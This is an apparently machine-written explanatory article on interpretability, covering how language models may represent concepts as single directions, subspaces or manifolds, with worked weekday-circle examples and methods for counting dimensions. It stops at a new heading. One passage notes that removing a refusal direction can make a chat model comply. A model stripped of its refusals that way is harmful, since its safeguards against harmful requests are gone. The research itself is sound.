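# Single directions, subspaces and manifolds as representations of concepts in language models

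## What does it mean to represent a concept as one number, a subspace or a manifold?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make a prediction, it computes long lists of numbers that hold information about the text, such as which language it is in, whether its tone is friendly, and which day of the week it mentions. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what these numbers represent. In the simplest case, a concept corresponds to one direction in the space of these numbers, and the position along that direction, a single value, shows how strongly the concept is present. Other concepts appear to need a flat space of several dimensions, or a curve or surface inside such a space. The distinction matters in practice because many of the tools for monitoring and controlling models from the inside assume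 that one direction is enough.

### Activations and directions

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that passes the tokens through a stack of layers. At every layer the model holds one vector of d numbers for each token, where d usually runs to thousands. This vector is the token's activation at that layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the main pathway through the layers, the residual stream, as a running total. Each layer computes two updates and adds them to the vector that it received:

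new activation = old activation + attention update + MLP update

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector, so information from an early layer can persist to the end, though a concept may lie along different directions at different layers.

A list of d numbers is also a point in a d-dimensional space. A direction is a fixed vector v of length 1 in that space. Projecting an activation h onto v means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The result, v·h, is a single number that gives the position of h along v. A scalar representation describes a concept by such a number. Several directions span a subspace, which is a flat space through the origin, and k perpendicular directions give k coordinates in it. An affine subspace is a subspace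 shifted away from the origin. It is often more realistic, since the activations for a concept rarely centre on zero.

Researchers look at directions rather than single entries of the vector because, as Barez and colleagues note, no operation in the residual stream singles out the coordinate axes. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a concept to line up with one of them.

### Tools for reading and changing activations

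The most common way to read a concept from a model's activations is with a linear probe. A researcher collects activations h from texts with known labels, say French and English, and fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b predicts the label. A concept with more than two values gets one list of weights per value. Researchers keep the probe simple because a large network's success might show only that the network had computed the answer itself.

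Difference in means requires no fitting. The researcher averages the activations with the concept present, averages those with it absent, and subtracts the second average from the first. The resulting vector points from "absent" to "present", and its length is the distance between the two averages.

Researchers change a concept in a model by steering: while the model runs, they add a multiple c of some vector v to its activations h (h → h + c·v) and observe how the output shifts. Braun (2026) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering needs little data, leaves the model's weights unchanged and takes almost no compute to apply. But its effects vary considerably from one input to the next, and for some behaviours it hardly works.

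Activation patching is a more surgical intervention. The researcher runs the model on a base text and on a source text that differs in the concept of interest, copies part of the source activation into the base run, and lets the model finish. If P is the operation that keeps only the part of a vector inside a chosen subspace, the patched activation is

h_base − P·h_base + P·h_source

Everything outside the subspace stays unchanged. If the base text contains Monday, the source text contains Thursday, and the model now answers as if the base text contained Thursday, then the subspace encodes the weekday in a form that later layers use. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes steering and patching as similar interventions, with steering used for adaptation and patching for analysis.

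### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts are directions goes back to word embeddings, the vectors that earlier systems assigned to single words. The vector from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the vector from "man" to "woman". But the pattern was inconsistent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that one well-known set of embeddings scored 75% on an early test of such analogies and below 30% on a larger one.

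For language models the idea has become the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode concepts as directions and add them together:

h ≈ α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₘvₘ

Each vᵢ is the direction of one concept and stays the same for every text, while the coefficient αᵢ is a single number that varies with the text. The strong version of the hypothesis covers every concept, and the weak version covers only some. Lee and colleagues object that nobody can refute the weak version, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the concepts it covers. They propose stating the hypothesis for one model, layer, concept and dataset at a time. That seems right, and it turns a general dispute about linearity into many smaller questions that can be answered.

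The number of concepts m is probably much larger than d. This is the superposition hypothesis, and it raises an obvious difficulty, since a space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. It has room for far more directions that are nearly perpendicular, however, and the arithmetic shows why that may be good enough. Projecting h on the direction of concept i gives

vᵢ·h = αᵢ + (the sum over all other concepts j of αⱼ times vᵢ·vⱼ)

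The sum on the right is interference. It stays small if the overlaps vᵢ·vⱼ are small and few concepts are present at once. For example, ten other concepts at strength 1 with overlaps of 0.01 cause an error of at most 0.1. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) uses the same reasoning to explain why linear probes work. There is less direct evidence for superposition in large models than its popularity suggests. Researchers often cite neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts as evidence, but Barez and colleagues point to work in which such neurons appear even when features do not outnumber neurons.

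If activations really are sums of a few directions out of a very long list, it should be possible to recover the list. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are networks that attempt this without labels. An encoder turns an activation h into a long vector z, mostly zeros, and a decoder D multiplies each entry of z by a direction of its own and adds up the results. Training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z, weighted by λ. Counting the active entries would measure sparsity more directly, but a count provides no useful gradient for training. The decoder directions must keep length 1 because otherwise the network could lower the penalty by shrinking every entry of z and lengthening the directions to compensate, without becoming any sparser. Each dictionary entry, with its direction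 and activation strength, is called a latent. Chris Olah mentions a dictionary with 13 million features in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). An SAE returns a list of directions whatever shape the underlying concepts have, so its output is not by itself evidence that concepts are directions.

### From rays to manifolds

In the formula above, each concept contributes a ray: a fixed direction with a variable length. That suits concepts that are present to a greater or lesser degree. It suits colour or the time of year less well, because a text can mention a colour emphatically or in passing (a matter of degree), and quite separately the colour can be red or green (a matter of value). Modell and colleagues accordingly give each concept f two quantities, an intensity ρ and a direction that itself depends on the text x:

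h(x) = the sum, over the concepts present in x, of ρ_f(x)·v_f(x)

If v_f never changes, the old hypothesis comes back.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write the generalisation as an "additive mixture of manifolds". A manifold here is a curve or curved surface of low dimension on which the activations for a concept's values appear to lie. Each active concept i contributes one point mᵢ from its own manifold, and the activation is the sum:

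h = m₁ + m₂ + … (over the few concepts active at the time)

When every manifold is a ray, this too reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that real networks follow the formula, and they call the term "manifold" partly a convention and partly a hope. Experiments find clouds of points that look like smooth curves, but nobody has shown that these meet the mathematical definition of a manifold.

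Such an object has an intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to fix a position on it, and a spanning dimension, which is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. A circle has intrinsic dimension one, since an angle is enough to locate any point on it, and spanning dimension two, since it fits in a plane but not in a line. The gap can be wider, as with a coiled wire, which has intrinsic dimension one and spanning dimension three.

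Modell and colleagues give a reason why a model might represent a simple quantity as a curve through many dimensions. A network's layers read activations largely through projections. Suppose a quantity z lies between 0 and 1. If later layers need only z itself, a gentle arc in a plane is enough. If they also need higher powers of z, up to zᵖ, each power has to be available as a projection, and the curve must bend through p + 2 dimensions when the vectors all have length 1. The argument shows that the extra dimensions would be useful for computation, but not that training produces them.

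The word "linear" has caused a lot of confusion because it can mean two things. Olah admits in the same note that an earlier definition from his own group did not separate them. The first is that features (the field's word for concepts as a model represents them) are one-dimensional. The second is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, so that two concepts combine by addition and a stronger presence means a longer vector. Olah considers the second far more important. He argues that most interpretability methods could adapt to features with several dimensions, but if concepts did not combine by addition, researchers would have to reconsider basic questions such as how to think about a network's weights.

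A circle of weekdays is linear in the sense that it lies in a flat plane and a model can add it to everything else in the activation, but not in the sense of lying on a line. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) make this point about their title, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, explaining that their circles are non-linear only in that the subspace around them has more than one dimension. The older linear subspace hypothesis was never restricted to one dimension. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) formulates it as the claim that some linear subspace, with any number of dimensions, contains all of the information about a concept.

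The survey by Lee and colleagues lists a recurrent network, a type of model that predates transformers, whose representation of token positions does violate mathematical linearity. The network stored the positions in concentric layers, like an onion. A vector's length helps distinguish positions, so lengthening the vector changes what it represents, not just how strongly it represents it.

### Seven weekdays on a circle

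An idealised example shows the difference between representing a concept with one number and with two. The seven weekdays are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle 0, and we ignore the rest of the activation. The Monday direction points from the centre of the circle to Monday.

| Day | Angle | Projection on the Monday direction | Projection on the perpendicular direction | Projection on a direction 13° from Monday, towards Tuesday |
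|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Tuesday | 51° | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 103° | −0.22 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Thursday | 154° | −0.90 | 0.43 | −0.78 |
| Friday | 206° | −0.90 | −0.43 | −0.97 |
| Saturday | 257° | −0.22 | −0.97 | −0.43 |
| Sunday | 309° | 0.62 | −0.78 | 0.43 |

The Monday projection alone does not distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, Wednesday from Saturday or Thursday from Friday. Together with the coordinate along the perpendicular direction, it identifies every day.

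The last column shows that turning the direction by about 13 degrees removes the ties, so a single number can in principle label all seven days. However, the order along the line becomes Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday, and the closest days are only 0.19 apart, compared with 0.87 for neighbours on the circle. No other angle separates the closest days further, and a modest amount of noise would blur the labels on the line while leaving them clear in the plane. Tilting does not help for a quantity that varies smoothly around the circle, such as the time of day, because every projection of the circle onto a line takes each value between its extremes twice.

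A scalar representation here means a projection onto a single direction. The angle is also a single number, but it is not a scalar representation in this sense, because computing it takes two projections and a non-linear formula.

How many numbers are enough also depends on the question. The Monday projection is enough to answer "is it Monday?", because Monday scores 1 and no other day scores above 0.62, so any cut-off in between, such as 0.8, gives perfect answers. Olah observes more generally that each point on a manifold defines its own ray, so anyone interested in one fixed value can still work with one direction. A successful probe for Monday is therefore not evidence that weekdays as a whole are one-dimensional. The same caution applies to the weekday circles that Engels and colleagues found in real models, which are less regular than this one.

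### Reading, changing and being a unit

The statement "the model represents X as a direction" combines three claims that need different evidence: that one number is enough to read the concept, that one direction is enough to change the model's behaviour, and that the direction is a unit of the model's own computation.

The claim about reading is the weakest, and a probe with good accuracy on held-out text supports it. Whether it holds always depends on how the researcher defines the concept. Lee and colleagues cite a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The information had been linearly readable all along, but the researchers had at first defined the concept differently.

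An accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. That information could be a by-product that later layers ignore. A probe can also pick up a correlated concept instead of the intended one. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which French passages in the training text are disproportionately about men, so a probe for French could learn to rely partly on gender.

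The claim about changing behaviour therefore requires an intervention, and the best vector for reading a concept is often the wrong one for changing it. Suppose a concept shifts activations by one unit along a first axis and not at all along a second, while unrelated variation affects both coordinates. The standard deviation of this variation is three times as large in the direction where the coordinates rise and fall together as in the direction where they move oppositely. The best linear probe weights the coordinates 1 and −0.8, because the second coordinate helps subtract the unrelated variation from the first. Steering with those weights would also lower the second coordinate, which the concept does not affect. Difference in means would give the concept's actual shift, which is along the first axis only.

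Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, put this more formally. A steering vector is a displacement between activations, and a probe is a rule for measuring them. If one axis is rescaled so that displacements along it double, the probe's weight on that axis must halve to give the same reading. Both are stored as lists of d numbers, but they are different kinds of object, and equating them requires an extra assumption about distance. Park and colleagues supply one, a way of measuring angles under which the vectors for reading a concept and for changing it coincide. Their proof covers the final layer, where the model turns its activation into a prediction, but it doesn't guarantee the same result in the middle layers, where most probing and steering takes place.

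Changing the day on the weekday circle is harder than reading whether it is Monday, because no single vector moves every day forward by one. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), while the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87). Moving forward one day is a rotation by 51 degrees. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday step to Thursday gives a point well outside the circle, about 1.8 from the centre.

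Calling a direction a unit of the model's computation means claiming that later layers use the position along it as a quantity in its own right, rather than as one coordinate of something larger. Successful steering does not establish this. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where adding one direction can make a chat model decline requests and removing it can make the model comply. Other structures that nobody has identified, including manifolds, may also represent refusal.

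Engels and colleagues treat several dimensions as one irreducible feature if no rotation and shift of the coordinates splits them into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude count as two one-dimensional features to the extent that they vary independently. Dog breeds also split into separate features if each breed has its own axis and only one is active at a time. A continuous circle does not split, because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values.

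Some researchers question whether a circle must then be the basic unit. Olah thinks it plausible that any multi-dimensional feature can also be written as a collection of one-dimensional ones, and suggests that continuity would favour a manifold, for example if "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that ordered circles of months can emerge when a network compresses and reconstructs one-dimensional features, so a circle in a plot does not prove that a model computes with circles. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) likewise treats curved structure as something simple features should be able to reconstruct. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) gives one good example, in which ten features, two or three of them active at a time, closely reproduce a curve of 150 points that tracks how many characters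 a line of text contains.

Both descriptions can therefore fit the same activations, so reconstruction accuracy can't show which one matches the model's computation. Interventions are more likely to distinguish them. If a model computes with the angle that represents a weekday, patching the whole plane should change its answer cleanly to the new day, while patching a single direction within the plane generally should not.

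## How can one measure how many dimensions a concept needs?

The answer depends on what "dimensions" means. For the weekday circle, a method that measures spanning dimension returns two, while a method that measures intrinsic dimension returns one, as does a probe that only has to recognise Monday. All three answers are correct, but they support different conclusions. Most available tests are also purely statistical, describing activations without changing anything inside the model.

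### Splitting a feature into parts

Engels and colleagues start from the distribution of a feature's values. A feature f with several dimensions assigns a list of numbers to every text on which it is active, and over many texts these lists form a cloud of points. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the coordinates divides them into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions:

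- Separable: a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b).
- Mixture: the cloud consists of two pieces that do not overlap, and b is always zero in one of them, so that piece has fewer dimensions than the whole.

Both conditions are necessary. Dog breeds meet only the second, because the presence of one breed rules out the others. Latitude and longitude meet only the first, because any place mentioned in a text has both.

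Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace each with a matter of degree. The separability index is

S(f) = the minimum of I(a; b) over all rotations

Here I is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing a reveals about b. It is zero when the two are independent, so a low S means that the feature is close to separable. The ε-mixture index is

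M_ε(f) = the maximum, over all directions v and constants c, of P( |v·f + c| < ε·√E[(v·f + c)²] )

M is the share of points inside a narrow band laid across the cloud at whatever angle and position captures the most points. When v has length 1, v·f + c measures how far a point lies from the band's centre line, and the band extends to ε times the root mean square of that distance on either side. A high M means that many points have a value of v·f + c close to zero, as in a mixture.

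A few idealised clouds show how the two indices behave at ε = 0.1:

| Cloud | Separability index S | Mixture index M | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (bell-shaped) | 0 bits | 8% | Reducible, separable |
| Two equally common features, never active together | 1 bit | at least 50% | Reducible, a mixture |
| Uniform circle | no upper limit | 22% | Irreducible |
| Seven weekdays on a circle | 1.95 bits | 29% | Close to irreducible |

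A Gaussian cloud can always be rotated to make its coordinates independent, so its S is zero. Now suppose the two exclusive features vary in strength but are never close to zero when active. Each feature is inactive on half of the texts, where its coordinate is exactly zero, so a band along the line where that coordinate is zero contains all of those points. Knowing one coordinate reveals only whether the other feature is active, which is one bit of information.

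On a circle of radius 1, a band through the centre extends 0.1 × √0.5 ≈ 0.07 to each side and holds only 4.5% of the points. A band near the edge holds more points because the circle runs almost parallel to it there. The best band has its centre line 0.887 from the centre of the circle and extends 0.1 × √(0.5 + 0.887²) ≈ 0.113 to each side. It therefore covers projections from 0.773 to 1, which contain arccos(0.773)/π, or about 22%, of the circle. For a perfectly thin circle, the separability index has no upper limit, because knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other.

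So the circle scores higher on the mixture index than the Gaussian, even though only the Gaussian is reducible. The two indices are useful only together, because a low M alone doesn't indicate a circle. Varying ε also helps. At ε = 0.01, the circle's score drops to about 7%, while the two exclusive features still score at least 50%. The weekdays score a little higher than the continuous circle because two days can share a projection (as Thursday and Friday do on the Monday direction), which puts two sevenths of the points in one band.

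Engels and colleagues compute both indices only for two-dimensional clouds. They estimate S by trying 1,000 rotation angles and counting points in a 40-by-40 grid, and they find the best band by gradient descent. The grid makes S finite for a circle, but when there are few points, it also makes S positive even for independent coordinates. The values are therefore meaningful only when compared with those of similarly sized clouds on the same grid. The researchers make this comparison by ranking 1,000 clusters of sparse autoencoder latents, and the weekday, month and year circles are all in the top 30. They concede that the degree of reducibility may be subjective and that most multi-dimensional features may need more than the two dimensions their procedure covers.

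### Probes with a limited rank

If labels are available, there is a more direct way to count. A linear probe for a concept with m values multiplies the activation by a d × m matrix W to get one score per value. A rank-limited probe builds that matrix from two thinner ones:

W = AB, where A is d × r and B is r × m

The probe thus reduces the activation to r numbers and computes all m scores from them. A researcher trains one probe for each r and plots accuracy on held-out texts against r. The value of r where accuracy levels off is the number of directions sufficient to read the concept linearly.

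Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, used such probes to compare transformers with state-space models, which carry a compressed running state through the text instead of using attention. They took sentences from Wikipedia that express facts such as a person's occupation or a country's capital, and trained probes to identify the object of the fact from the activation at its last token. In transformers, a single direction accounts for a disproportionate share of the variance in activations, while state-space models spread the variance much more evenly. At equal rank, the probes were about equally accurate on both designs, and removing the directions of greatest variance hurt both to a similar degree. The spread of variance across the whole activation space is evidently a poor guide to how many dimensions one concept needs, and high-variance directions do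 not necessarily carry the concept.

The rank where the curve levels off depends on both noise and geometry. If we add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to both coordinates of the ideal weekday circle, classifying days by their position along the direction tilted 13 degrees from Monday, which separates all seven days, is right about 63% of the time, compared with 97% using the plane. A researcher would conclude that weekdays need two dimensions. With noise of only 0.05, the single direction is enough to identify the right day more than 98% of the time, so the same circle appears to need one dimension.

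The result also depends on the probe's design. If a rank-one probe adds no constants to its scores, every score is a multiple of the same number, so the probe can predict at most two values. Such a probe can't distinguish all seven days of the week, whatever the activations look like. For a concept with only two values, such as true and false, only the difference between the two scores matters, so rank one is enough to express any linear probe. Rank-limited probes therefore can't show that a yes-or-no concept has several dimensions.

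### Scoring rival shapes

A rank says nothing about shape. Two dimensions have room for a circle, an arc or a few separate clusters. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, propose a method for comparing such candidates on the same activations. It works as follows:

1. The researcher picks a shape and writes down how far apart any two labels should be on it. If dates run from 0 to 1 over the year and two of them differ by δ, a line puts them δ apart, while a circle puts them 2·sin(π·min(δ, 1 − δ)) apart, which makes December a neighbour of January. For clusters, the distance is 0 between equal labels and 1 between different ones.
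2. Classical multidimensional scaling, a standard technique for turning a table of distances into a map, finds coordinates for the labels that match these distances.
3. A linear regression finds the matrix W that best maps activations x to those coordinates.
4. On held-out texts, the researcher compares the distances after projection with the ideal distances d_ij:

stress = Σ (‖W(x_i − x_j)‖ − d_ij)² / Σ d_ij²

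Zero stress is a perfect fit. Tiblias and colleagues report its negative logarithm, so higher scores are better.

They applied the method to questions about time. Each prompt describes three people who did something at different times, and the model has to name one of them, for example the person who did it first. They tried seven shapes on eight tasks, with models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The scores below are for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and leave out two shapes and two tasks.

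| What the question is about | Line | Logarithmic line | Semicircle | Circle | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of calendar dates | 1.85 | 1.23 | 2.15 | 2.27 | 0.46 |
| Season of a date | 6.31 | 6.23 | 6.55 | 6.52 | 6.85 |
| Warm or cold month | 6.31 | 6.31 | 6.31 | 0.00 | 6.31 |
| Duration | 1.87 | 2.94 | 2.10 | 1.87 | 1.16 |
| Date of a historical event | 1.81 | 1.74 | 1.99 | 1.71 | 0.58 |
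| Time of day | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 1.21 | 0.89 |

The prompts in the top three rows contain the same kind of dates and differ only in the question at the end, but the best shape changes from a circle to clusters when the question is about seasons. The number of dimensions this model needs for dates therefore depends on the task and on where in the text the researcher takes the activation. This supports the narrow, case-by-case claims that Lee and colleagues recommend.

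The row for warm and cold months shows that the method fails when a concept has only two values. Two clusters fit every shape except the circle equally well, because two points have no order. The circle is ruled out only because its distance formula puts the labels 0 and 1 in the same place. Tiblias and colleagues recommend simpler probes for such concepts.

Elsewhere, the winning shape usually did about as well in repeated cross-validation as those ranked second to fourth. After the researchers resampled the data 500 times, the winner was statistically different from all the others on every task except warm and cold months. I put limited weight on that step, since resampling adds no new data, and with enough repetitions even a trivial difference becomes significant.

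A comparison with shuffled labels is more informative. When Tiblias and colleagues assigned the labels at random, the circle's score for calendar dates fell by 0.93, and the cluster score for seasons fell by 4.51. The circle's score for the time of day fell by only 0.22 in the Llama model and 0.07 in the Qwen model. The circle fits the time of day best of the seven shapes, but it scores barely better than it does with random labels. Each prompt in this task gives the current time as well as the times of three people's actions, and Tiblias and colleagues suggest that the representations of these two kinds of time may interfere with each other. They did find a clear circle earlier in the prompt, at the last token of a clock time.

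The method can only rank the shapes a researcher thinks to test. In a separate test with cities, a sphere fitted better than a flat map or a cylinder in all three model families, but a comparison limited to flat shapes would have ranked a flat shape first. The advantage of the logarithmic line for durations is also uncertain, because the durations in the prompts were spaced roughly logarithmically.

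### Why ordered data bend

Researchers often notice curved representations in a principal component plot, which shows the activations along the two or three perpendicular directions in which they vary most. A well-known problem is that the plotting technique itself can produce such curves. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) analyses this effect mathematically and illustrates it with the roll-call votes of the 2005 United States House of Representatives. A map of the legislators based on how similarly they voted shows horseshoes, a pattern characteristic of several techniques, including principal component analysis.

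The reason is easiest to see for items with a simple order, such as the years of a century, at positions t from 0 to 1. Suppose that neighbouring years have similar activations and that the similarity fades quickly with distance. The leading principal components are then approximately waves along the order, starting with cos(πt) and cos(2πt). Since

cos(2πt) = 2·cos²(πt) − 1

plotting one against the other gives a parabola. The years form an arch although nothing about them is curved except that distant years are about equally dissimilar.

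A principal component plot is a linear projection, so an arch in the plot reflects a real bend in the activations, and the curve spans more than one dimension. *Distance Correlation Methods for Discovering Associations in Large Astrophysical Databases* (2013) treats both the compression to two dimensions and the data themselves as possible causes of horseshoes in astronomical data. But a smooth order is enough to produce an arch, so an arch is not evidence that a model uses the curve in its computation. The semicircle that came out best for historical events in the table above is roughly what one would expect for any ordered quantity.

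The same reasoning applies to circles. If the order wraps around, the leading waves are cos(2πt) and sin(2πt), and the plot shows a circle. A circle of months therefore shows that December resembles January about as much as June resembles July. This rules out a horseshoe, whose ends lie far apart, but it doesn't show what later layers do with the months.

### Counts that depend on the coordinates

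Parallel analysis is a common method for deciding how many principal components of a dataset stand out from noise. It shuffles each column separately, which destroys the correlations between columns, and keeps only the leading components of the original data whose variance exceeds what the shuffled data produce.

Karasan (2026) points out in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* that the result depends on the coordinate axes, which are largely arbitrary in a language model's activation space. One can rotate all activations and adjust the neighbouring weights to compensate without changing the model's outputs. The rotation also preserves the variances of the principal components, but it changes the shuffled data.

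The number of components that parallel analysis counts can depend on the choice of coordinate axes. If all the variation lies along one axis, shuffling that column doesn't change its variance, so the real component doesn't exceed the shuffled one and parallel analysis counts zero components. If the same data are rotated so that the variation lies along the direction (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), shuffling breaks the correlations between the coordinates. The largest variance in the shuffled data then drops to roughly 4/9 of the original (the square of 2/3), and parallel analysis counts one component.

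Karasan tested the effect on five small language models with five rotations each, using texts from three question-answering datasets. In the median comparison, 79% of the texts got a different number of components after the rotation. The typical change was 2 components, where the original count was around 39. But when Karasan used the components to classify whether a text contained the evidence for an answer, the rotation flipped 26% of the decisions in the median comparison. Repeating the shuffling with a new random seed, without a rotation, changed none of 1,200 decisions, so chance does not explain the result. An error of two components hardly matters for a count of 39, but it would make it impossible to tell whether a concept has one dimension or two.

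The other tests in this section depend less on the choice of axes. A rotation cannot change the rank of a matrix, both irreducibility indices search over all rotations, and the regression behind supervised scaling works equally well in rotated coordinates. However, if a researcher first rescales every coordinate to the same variance, as is common, the results depend on the original axes.

### Estimating intrinsic dimension from neighbours

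None of the methods so far returns one for a circle in general, because all of them fit flat spaces or shapes chosen in advance. Estimators of intrinsic dimension use the distances between neighbouring points instead. On a curve, doubling the distance from a point roughly doubles the number of neighbours within reach. On a surface it quadruples the number, and in general the number grows as the distance to the power D, where D is the intrinsic dimension. If r₁ is the distance to a point's (k/2)-th nearest neighbour and r₂ the distance to its k-th, then roughly

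r₂/r₁ ≈ 2^(1/D)

A ratio of 2 indicates a curve, and a ratio of 1.41 indicates a surface. An estimator called GRIDE fits the dimension D to the ratios for all points by maximum likelihood. The researcher sets the neighbourhood size k.

That choice can determine the result. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) found a higher intrinsic dimension for nouns than for prepositions at nearly every layer of the model Qwen3-8B, but the sample had more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. With 25 different words of each kind and 400 occurrences each, prepositions had the higher dimension, so the first result doesn't show that nouns have richer meanings.

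They explain this by the tendency of activations for the same word to lie close together. If a word occurs more than k times in the sample, each occurrence's k nearest neighbours are mostly other occurrences of that word, so the estimate describes how one word varies with its context. If each word occurs less often, the neighbourhood extends to other words and the estimate describes the vocabulary. With N samples spread evenly over n words, the switch begins at n = N/k, which is about 78 words for 10,000 samples and k = 128. Osman and colleagues confirmed the rule for values of k from 16 to 512.

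Such an estimator works badly for weekdays. If a researcher collected 1,000 sentences for each day and set k to 128, the estimate would mostly reflect how the representation of a single day, such as Monday, varies from sentence to sentence. The circle through the seven days would barely affect it. Averaging the sentences for each day removes that variation but leaves only seven points. Osman and colleagues also cite work by Schulte and Rügamer, who found that common estimators do not track the true intrinsic dimension of neural representations at all. I think it is best to avoid these estimators for a single concept with few values.

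### From statistics to causes

A model may compute a two-dimensional circle of weekdays and then use only one direction of it, for instance to decide whether a shop that closes on Mondays is open. Every statistical test would still return the circle. Engels and colleagues are open about this limitation, and in an appendix they give an alternative definition based on interventions. It uses the patching formula from the previous section, where P projects onto a subspace. The subspace is a "representation space" for a task if, for every pair of texts in the task,

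output(h_base − P·h_base + P·h_source) = output(h_source)

The number of dimensions a task needs is the dimension of the smallest subspace for which replacing the part of the activation in that subspace with the source text's is always enough to produce the source text's answer. Engels and colleagues did not adopt this as their main definition because it requires a fixed set of prompts, so it cannot discover features without supervision.

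This is the most direct test of the claim about changing behaviour. For the question about the shop, one dimension may be enough, while "which day is two days after Monday?" may need two, even though the weekdays have the same statistics in both cases. Finding a single direction that works for every pair shows that one dimension is enough, but a failed search may only mean that the researcher did not find the right direction.

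Tiblias and colleagues ran a weaker intervention, adding random noise at the token that expresses the time, but only inside the subspace their method had found. The Llama model's accuracy fell even when the subspace had just two dimensions, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that the model uses information in that subspace, but not that the circular shape matters, because the noise moves points along the circle as well as away from it.

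Rank-limited probes are the obvious choice for the claim about reading. Supervised scaling supports the same kind of claim, since its matrix W is a linear probe trained to predict positions on a shape. Parallel analysis and the neighbour-based estimators describe a cloud of activations and support none of the three claims on their own.

The claim that a feature is a unit of the model's computation is the hardest to test. The irreducibility indices give some evidence, but they can only rule out certain ways of splitting the feature. Later layers could still use parts of a statistically irreducible feature separately. The most convincing evidence would be that the feature is irreducible by both indices, and that patching all of its coordinates together changes the answer cleanly while patching any smaller part does not.

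## When is a single direction enough?

A single direction is enough to read a concept if an activation's position along it contains all the information the full activation has about that concept. This is exactly true in one simple case, and the ways real activations differ from that case explain much of the evidence on truth, places and dates.

### When one projection loses nothing

Suppose that activations without a concept follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ₀, and activations with it follow one with mean μ₁. Both have the same covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The probability density at an activation h is then proportional to

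exp(−½(h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ))

where μ is μ₁ or μ₀, and aᵀb means the same as a·b. The log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities, measure how strongly h favours "present" over "absent":

log-odds = −½(h − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₁) + ½(h − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₀)

Multiplying out the brackets gives −½hᵀΣ⁻¹h from the first term and +½hᵀΣ⁻¹h from the second. These cancel, which leaves

log-odds = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹h + constant

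The activation now appears only through its projection onto w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). Given this projection, the other d − 1 dimensions add no information about the concept.

The direction w is the difference in means corrected for noise, and the correction can be large. In the earlier example of a probe that subtracts unrelated variation, the formula gives the probe's weights, in the ratio 1 to −0.8. The result does not guarantee accuracy. If the two distributions overlap heavily, the projection will often give the wrong answer, but no other way of reading the activation would do better.

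### How the condition fails

When the covariances differ, the formula keeps a quadratic term. In an extreme case, the means are equal and only the spread differs. Suppose each of 100 independent coordinates has a standard deviation of 1 without the concept and 3 with it. The activation's length is then about 10 without the concept and about 30 with it, so length separates the two cases almost perfectly. A cut-off on any single projection is right at most 62% of the time.

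A concept may also have several sub-kinds, each with its own mean μₖ. If sub-kind k makes up a share πₖ of the cases, the log-odds become

log(Σₖ πₖ·exp(wₖ·h + cₖ)), with wₖ = Σ⁻¹(μₖ − μ₀) and a constant cₖ for each sub-kind

They now depend on as many projections as there are independent directions wₖ. A single compromise direction may still work passably. For example, a direction halfway between two perpendicular shifts of equal length captures 71% of the length of each.

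The hardest case is a concept whose effect on activations depends on the context. If the concept shifts activations one way in half of all contexts and the opposite way in the other half, the difference between the mean activations with and without it is zero. Detecting the concept then requires combining the activations non-linearly with information about the context.

### True and false statements

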